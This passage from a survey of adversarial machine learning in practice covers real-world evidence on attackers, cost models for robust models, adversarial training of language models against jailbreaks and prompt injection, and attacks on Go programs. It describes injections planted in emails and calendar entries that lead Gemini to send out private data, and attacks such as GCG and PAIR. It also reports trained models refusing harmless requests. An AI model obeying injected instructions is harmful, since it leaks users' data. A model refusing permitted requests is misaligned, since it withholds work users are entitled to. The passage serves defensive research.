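Researchers carried out the attack on Magika, and there are very few accounts of criminals using gradients against a deployed system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for such accounts. The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

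They then examined a commercial phishing detector, which analyses screenshots of web pages to find fakes of well-known sites. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the name (16). Some pages combined several tricks. Such methods require no knowledge of the model, and phishers have used them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

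Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these pages were unlikely to have come from gradient computations, but they could not rule it out, because a finished image does not show how its maker chose the changes. In slides for a 2023 conference, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their sample also misses fully successful adversarial examples, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have classified such an example as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it.

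For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues spent ten months collecting phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that the recipients had then reported. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website hides its malicious content from security software. If cloaking keeps the malicious page from a detector, the detector cannot recognise it, however robust its model is. The sample leaves out every message that also fooled its recipient.

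Attackers can also exploit the software around a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes a picture before classification. Resizing turns the picture into a different one, which the model then labels correctly. In another experiment, researchers stopped real self-driving cars by projecting images of people onto the road. This attack exploited the sensible policy of stopping for anything shaped like a person. Adversarial training within a small ε would not help against either attack.

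### Layers of defence and the cost of an attack

Most research papers test a single model that answers every query immediately. Facebook's protection against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, has four layers:

- The first looks for automated activity, such as many requests in a short time.
- The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
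- The fourth examines the content, and includes the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack.

A post must get past all four layers. A blocked user usually can't tell which one was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A query attack needs hundreds of quick, consistent answers, so the first layer might stop it before the classifier's robustness mattered. But extra components do not always add security. Gmail also has several layers, and its sorting step created a weakness that the individual scanners did not have.

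The number of queries is also a poor guide to the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two people from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest. Both they and the person working alone who used 608 queries relied mainly on knowledge of how web pages work, which a query count does not capture. The team with 9,982 queries had apparently automated its attack and may have spent the least human effort.

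Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He thought optimising an adversarial example took little effort compared with engineering many varied attacks that share no obvious signature. Since many simpler attacks already got past detectors, he saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples.

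### When a robust model is worth having

If attackers have cheaper options, a company may gain little from a more robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out the trade-off with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives a break-even loss of

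z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, k is 1 and the formula becomes z = pA. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points. Bunzel's average loss for robust networks on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, so a network with that loss would be worse than the ordinary model in the first case and slightly better in the second.

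The assumptions favour the robust model, since real robust models still fail against many attacks. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. This is far above the roughly ninefold increase for ten-step PGD.

They recommend reducing p by other means first. A company can require users to register, add hand-written rules, retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of predictions. They apply this advice to eight cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. In one real crime, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. Requiring fingerprints or in-person registration would have made this much harder without any change to the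 model.

For the antivirus company Cylance, however, Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a more robust model, because customers had the software on their own computers and attackers could examine it for as long as they liked. Researchers had studied the product, worked out which features it treated as signs of a safe file, and used them to make malware look harmless. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments and banks, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

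They consider white-box evasion generally impractical, with an attack rate close to zero, except against stolen models and models that customers can take apart. Magika is a similar case because its weights were public. Gmail still found a better remedy than adversarial training, which supports their broader advice to look beyond the model.

### Whether AI agents have changed the costs

These arguments date from 2022 and 2023, when attackers needed skilled people to turn an idea into a working tool. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, as their attacks on published defences in AutoAdvExBench suggest, so the expense Berlin described has probably fallen a great deal.

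Attackers do not yet seem to have made much use of this for adversarial examples. In a 2026 report for the security company ReliaQuest, Jia finds that criminals mostly add AI to methods that already work, such as phishing, where it saves time and removes visible mistakes. Google describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning ability of its Gemini model. The campaign shows that some attackers will send queries on a large scale, but these attackers were trying to reproduce a model, not to get malicious content past one.

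*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese's view that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, so the claim is not a new observation about 2026. The paper itself argues that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

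Cheaper engineering makes both familiar and sophisticated attacks easier, so it may not change which kind attackers prefer. They would shift towards sophisticated attacks if defenders became good at stopping familiar ones. Raff and colleagues expect that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way into well-protected systems, and advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

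### What incident records leave out

Records of attacks on AI systems exist. *Position* (2024), a paper that argues for systematic reporting, lists bypassed malware detectors and failures in the perception systems of self-driving cars. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones but has only 32 security incidents. Many resulted from not following standard security and privacy practice.

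Such small numbers are weak evidence that attacks are rare. A company may prefer not to publicise a breach, and it cannot report one it never noticed. Evasion attacks are especially easy to miss because they are designed to make malicious inputs look ordinary. Incident records are more useful for showing which attacks happen than for estimating how many.

### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys include companies that have never reported an incident. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most did not know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. Raff and colleagues report that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021)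 cites what is probably the same survey, in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

Later studies found similar attitudes. A 2021 study summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2022 about defences against adversarial attacks, the general response was "Why do so?" In a follow-up published in 2023, some respondents did report evasion and poisoning attacks.

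These answers show what practitioners worry about, which may have little to do with how exposed they are. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) therefore asked what outsiders could see and do. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI answered at least part of the anonymous questionnaire. About half had models in production. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The conditions for a black-box attack existed in 34.6% of cases, a figure that may or may not include the white-box systems.

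They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Published attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
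| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on query counts that are rarely allowed in practice, and ask for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. But an attack that needs 500 queries can also be run where an outsider can make 5,000. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the eleven attacks. For those systems, published query attacks are realistic at least in the number of queries they need.

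The low figure for white-box access may also understate the risk. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker has access to a model similar to the private one, as with the fine-tuned speech recognisers that Nafez and colleagues attacked. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, which would exclude, for example, undetected theft of model weights.

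The sample came largely from personal contacts, LinkedIn and online AI communities, and leaned towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. Each system also counts equally in the percentages, regardless of how much harm an attack could do. A bank's fraud detector counts the same as an internal sales forecast, although far more people have a reason to attack the fraud detector.

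The questionnaire also asked people how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with about half between 25 and 75. The researchers judged them too uninformative to use, so a practitioner who reports no attacks may have faced none or may have failed to recognise them.

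## Language models and Go programs

Gmail's file sorter and a phishing detector choose from a short list of answers, so a tester can easily tell when an attack has fooled them. A large language model writes free text, and when it works as an agent it also uses tools, for example to read and send email. Developers train such models against two main threats. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read while working for somebody else.

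### Why the min-max method fits badly

Mądry and colleagues' objective needs a perturbation set S, a loss that measures failure, and a fast search for the worst case in S. Image classification provides all three. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that each is much harder to obtain for language models.

Limiting the attacker to small changes makes sense for images because the right label depends on the original picture, but a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user phrases the request. There is no set distance from an original text that separates attacks from irrelevant changes, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

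Success is also harder to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the replies. These judges are less reliable than people, and some count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even harmless ones. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. Testers must also check that the model is still useful, since it could avoid harmful replies by refusing every request. Prompt injection is easier to judge because a tester can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email.

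The search is slow because text is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. PGD relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate that one standard automated attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs of the model, whereas adversarial training on images often uses ten steps of PGD. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts still often found better attacks than the automated methods did. Training on automated attacks may therefore miss the worst case by a wide margin.

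### What developers use as S

Developers have adapted adversarial training by choosing sets that they can search.

| Training examples | Perturbation set S | Could an outsider send them? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised text | Every string of a fixed number of tokens added to a request | Yes |
| Perturbed embeddings | Small shifts in the numbers that represent each token | No |
| Perturbed activations | Shifts in the numbers inside the network's hidden layers | No |
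| Attacks found by another model | Whatever text that model can produce | Yes |

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 with the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, trains on optimised text. It was the first method of this kind to make a language model clearly more robust to several attacks. To save computation, R2D2 refreshes each attack only once every few training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one update of the model's weights still took 26 minutes on a single graphics processor.

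Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the model's embeddings during training instead of searching through text. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each token, and gradient steps work on these numbers much as they do on pixels. The attack could move each embedding by between 5% and 30% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model and method. Different tokens usually lie further apart than that, so the allowed set S probably contains no readable text except the original request. This is in effect a feature-space attack, so, as with PGD examples for malware, training against it may not protect the model from inputs that people can actually send.

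Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues introduced in 2024, perturbs the activations in the hidden layers instead. Their attack raises the ordinary training loss without targeting any particular harmful reply. Xhonneux and colleagues report that in some cases the method helped remove a language model's responses to hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data.

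The fourth approach uses one model to write attacks and trains another to resist them. Xhonneux and colleagues regard training on a fixed set of attacks as adding data, because the attacks do not adapt to the model as it learns. Google and OpenAI have used attacks found by other models to train commercial products.

### The objective for perturbed embeddings

The main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, called CAT, trains on harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a harmful one, and on ordinary conversations. Leaving out the weights on the terms, its objective is

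min over θ of E[ −log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E[ −log f(v | u) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y the safe reply, ŷ the harmful reply, and f the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to a reply. The perturbation δ is the allowed shift in the embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first two terms train the model to make the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely under that shift. The last term trains it to give a useful reply v to an ordinary request u. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the model might refuse everything without such a term.

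Suppose the model under attack gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful one 0.5. The first two terms then add up to 1.61 − 0.69, or 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.50. It keeps falling without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero, even when the model is already safe. In early experiments the second term tended to dominate training and made models refuse harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues set a cut-off beyond which lowering it further has almost no effect.

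This differs slightly from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The attack finds the shift that makes one harmful reply, ŷ, most likely, but the training step minimises a loss that also includes the safe reply, so another shift within the budget may give a higher loss. Even with a perfect defence against ŷ, the model could still give a different harmful reply, so a low training loss does not provide the kind of guarantee it does for classifiers.

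A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It trains the model to raise the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one by a fixed factor relative to the original model, about 7.4 with the usual setting. CAPO penalises overshooting this target as well as falling short of it, so training puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything.

### Results on text attacks and the cost in refusals

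Xhonneux and colleagues tested several small open models with 40 harmful requests and three automated text attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). R2D2 was trained on GCG, while CAT and CAPO were trained on no text attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate and, in the last column, the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
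|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped against attacks that use real text, although S, the set of allowed perturbations, contained almost no real text. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request, so the protection came from the perturbations rather than the extra training. But a model protected against one attack could still be vulnerable to another. PAIR still succeeded on most requests against Mistral-7B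 after CAT training and against the R2D2 model, although the paper's text gives a lower figure of 40% for R2D2.

These tests were small and used general-purpose attacks. The attacks searched for weaknesses in each defended model, but Xhonneux and colleagues did not redesign them to exploit the defence. They did run one of the usual checks for masked gradients, an attack with no limit on the embedding shifts. It succeeded against every model, as it should if the gradients are not masked.

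R2D2 needed about 130 times as many passes through the model as CAT or CAPO to make one training example. Over the whole of training, it needed about 700 times as many as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. A version of CAPO with one attack step cut GCG's success rate on a small Gemma model by 62.5 percentage points, more than the ten-step version did. One-step training on images had given networks no protection against attacks with more steps, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version of CAPO only against GCG, so it could have the same problem.

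R2D2 refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had learned to react to grammar as well as meaning. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" CAT made Phi-3-Mini refuse 14 of the harmless requests, up from one before training, so perturbing embeddings does not by itself prevent refusals of harmless requests.

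Standard tests of usefulness had not detected these refusals. Developers normally wrap a user's message in a chat template, fixed formatting that marks it as part of a conversation, but the usual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, omits the template. On that version, the R2D2 model scored 61.7, slightly above the original Zephyr-7B's 60.3. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr-7B with CAT refused 217, while the original model refused none. A developer who measured safety with the template and usefulness without it would miss these refusals.

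### Larger models

Developers keep building larger models, so it matters whether larger models are easier or harder to protect. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers, for example to recognise spam, so that they could count successful attacks without a judge.

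Model size alone was not a reliable defence. One attack fooled the smallest model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they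 needed more computation in total because each example took more computation to process.

The benefit carried over to a weaker attack that the models had not trained on, and was about as large as it was against the training attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's text slightly within the input, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. A bigger move defeated the defence at every model size. S can therefore be too narrow even when the attack method stays the same.

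Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly attackers and defenders must increase their computation. For a model of any fixed size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. But larger models shifted the whole curve of attack computation against defence computation in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacks would eventually require more computation than the defence. This extrapolates from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers only use more computation and do not find better methods.

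### Google's training of Gemini

The most informative test of a commercial model is in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. They simulated an attacker who can plant text in an email or calendar entry that Gemini will read. The attacker wants Gemini to send out private information that the attacker doesn't already know, such as a passport number. On an undefended Gemini 2.0 model, the team could produce a highly successful injection for less than $10.

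To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues wrote varied conversations involving different tools and private data, and used automated attackers to generate many thousands of successful injections. They then ran the model again with a warning in its prompt to get good replies for it to learn from, and kept only those that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. These replies were close to the model's normal style, so training on them was less likely to make it worse at other work. Google used them for supervised training and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour.

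The team then ran new attacks on both generations of Gemini. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The figures are the attacks' success rates.

| Task | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
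| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. It fell most for Beam Search, whose injections do not read as ordinary language, and less for the two attacks that use natural sentences. TAP was almost as effective as before in the calendar task, and in both tasks it needed fewer queries against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0.

A fixed test gave a much more favourable result. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections designed for Gemini 2.0, using tools not in its training data. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team writes that without the new attacks it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had low reported attack success under fixed tests but failed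 once the attackers adapted.

The comparison between generations does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that better instruction-following sometimes makes a model easier to hijack, and suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability hid part of the training's benefit. They also report no noticeable loss of general ability, citing the model's high place on a public leaderboard. A version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have been a better comparison for measuring both the benefit and any loss of ability.

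In the calendar task, a simple warning protected against TAP far better than adversarial training did. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 when the model was told not to reveal private information, 94.6% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as one layer among several, and the real product has further safeguards that these tests did not include.

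### OpenAI's browser agent and later models

OpenAI trains its browser agent against an attacker that keeps learning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections, with access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025 it released one such version to all users of the browser.

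This is closer to the min-max method than training on a fixed collection, because the attacks change as the agent improves. But the announcement gives no success rates before or after training, so it does not show how much the agent improved. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and compares it to online fraud. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later attacking model trained by self-play. It reports that OpenAI's newest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer measure improvement.

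More attacks do not always make better training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case where training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. Dyrmishi and colleagues had already found that variety seemed to matter more than quantity when they trained text classifiers.

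Recent models score well on some tests of prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the model as 99.99% robustness to direct injections, which come from the user, and 97.13% to indirect ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection.

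A single-attempt success rate can be misleading when attackers can try again. VentureBeat summarises the figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

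These later scores do not show how much adversarial training contributed, because they come from finished models and developers change many other things between one model and the next. A developer could measure the contribution by running the same adaptive attacks on one model just before and just after adversarial training.

### Nine rounds of training in Go

Attacks and robustness are much easier to define in the board game Go. An attack succeeds if it wins the game, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a program that plays better against attackers is a better player. The best programs also play far better than any human. If adversarial training could produce a fully robust system anywhere, Go would seem a good candidate.

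In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It won by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones arranged in a ring, a mistake people can easily learn to avoid.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. KataGo's developer had already added positions with rings of stones to a small fraction of its training games. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against it, the adversary won 92% of games. This further training used 8% as much computation as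 the defence.

They then tried repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it had learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It usually learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

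The table gives the win rates of adversaries against different versions of KataGo. A "visit" is one position KataGo examines while choosing a move, so more visits make it stronger. It is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further trained | 4,096 | 65% |
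| KataGo, December 2023 | New, with a different strategy | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further trained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |

Nine rounds of adversarial training gave KataGo partial protection. A new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and without access to the versions from earlier rounds. It won easily when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but almost never when it searched 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games even against a very deep search.

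The successful adversaries mostly used new variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the network design used in most Go programs is not the only cause of the weakness.

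Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied set of attacks might still make a Go program robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. Nine rounds were not enough in their experiments, but that doesn't show the method can never work.

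### Whether defences are improving

The Go results support part of Rando and colleagues' argument. KataGo is not robust even though success in Go is clearly defined, so the difficulty of defining harm cannot be the only obstacle to making language models robust. Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can solve language-model security in general if they cannot solve narrower, well-defined problems. They recommend that each paper either demonstrate a real danger or study a precise problem on which others can measure progress. Go programs and the spam filters in Howe and colleagues' work both provide problems of the second kind.

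The claim in their paper's title, that the field "is not making any progress", is harder to defend in full. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved. The Gemini figures fit that distinction, since the average success rate fell by more than half between generations while the best attack in the calendar task still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The average matters to a company facing many unskilled attackers, but the worst case matters more when one success could do great harm.

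Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model should never give out certain information, whereas a classifier must still recognise cats in the right pictures. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a model must never say, and harder to check that it never says it. A model can also learn to avoid harmful replies by avoiding useful ones too, as R2D2's refusals illustrate.

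Their observation that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods may already be out of date, because by the end of 2025 OpenAI's attacking model had found strategies that its human testers had not. Stronger automated attackers make adversarial training more practical, but the results remain hard for outsiders to check. Companies often change their models and safeguards without announcing it, so a test result may no longer apply by the time somebody tries to reproduce it.

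Rando and colleagues also consider the view that these problems look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. This view seems partly right, since attackers can write whatever they like in tests of language models, which is much closer to real attacks than a budget of 8/255. But the small budget let researchers measure their progress on CIFAR-10, and no comparable record exists for language models.

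## How to evaluate a defence

A model's true robust accuracy for a perturbation set S is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change in S. An attacker who starts from those test inputs and stays inside S can never push accuracy below this figure, regardless of their knowledge or search method. Testers can rarely compute it exactly, but they can sometimes narrow it down. For example, if a verification method proves 35% of the inputs safe and the strongest known attack leaves 50% correctly classified, the true figure lies between 35% and 50%.

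Only the 35% is a guarantee. Most published scores are like the 50%, which counts the inputs on which one attack failed. A better attack might succeed on them. Neither figure covers an attacker who makes changes outside S or picks the starting inputs. For example, a spammer can write a new message from scratch and keep using whatever gets through.

Researchers disagree about whether testers should prioritise searching S as hard as possible or studying more realistic attackers.

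### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one.

Assuming that the attacker knows the defence is also prudent, because secrets leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and credentials on a badly configured server. The email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned, and researchers used those scores to train a substitute model.

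Attacks also improve after a designer publishes a defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier defences, so the attacks may do badly against a new one until somebody adapts them. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can almost always run 1,000, so a defence that withstands only the shorter search offers little protection.

Weaker tests have been unreliable. By 2018, three re-evaluations had overturned the claims made for 18 defences, and more recent defences for language models have failed in the same way. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested some detectors of adversarial examples against an attacker unaware of the detector, to show that some failed even then. They now regret not making this purpose clear, and ask designers not to cite the paper to justify such an easy test.

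### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, agreed that weak tests had misled the field, but doubted that a better search of S would make real systems safer. They looked for a real product that attackers would have to fool with a change nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

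| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an unnoticeable change | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
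| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching an illegal boxing stream will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to stay within a small ε. To imitate such an attacker, Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on the results. It took a median of six tries to fool the network. An attack that changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

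Attackers also tend to use the easiest method. Making a stop sign that fools a car's classifier takes expertise and may not work, while anyone can knock the sign over. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down.

An attacker who can use any mistake does not need to change the input. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.9% of unaltered images and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.4%. Someone submitting random test images would need about 14 tries on average to find a mistake by the ordinary network, but only about six for the adversarially trained one. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, objects that the number of mistakes usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

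Eykholt and colleagues find that papers on attacks often assume access that a real attacker would not have. In one such paper, a nurse or doctor evades a system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker has the detector's weights and knows some or all of the hospital's access log, which averages 82,498 requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 of these requests. They also note that a technician with access to the detector could simply bypass it.

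The system around a model can make an attack harder or create new weaknesses. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even with full knowledge of the software and models. But many weaknesses came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

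### Whether strict tests reject useful defences

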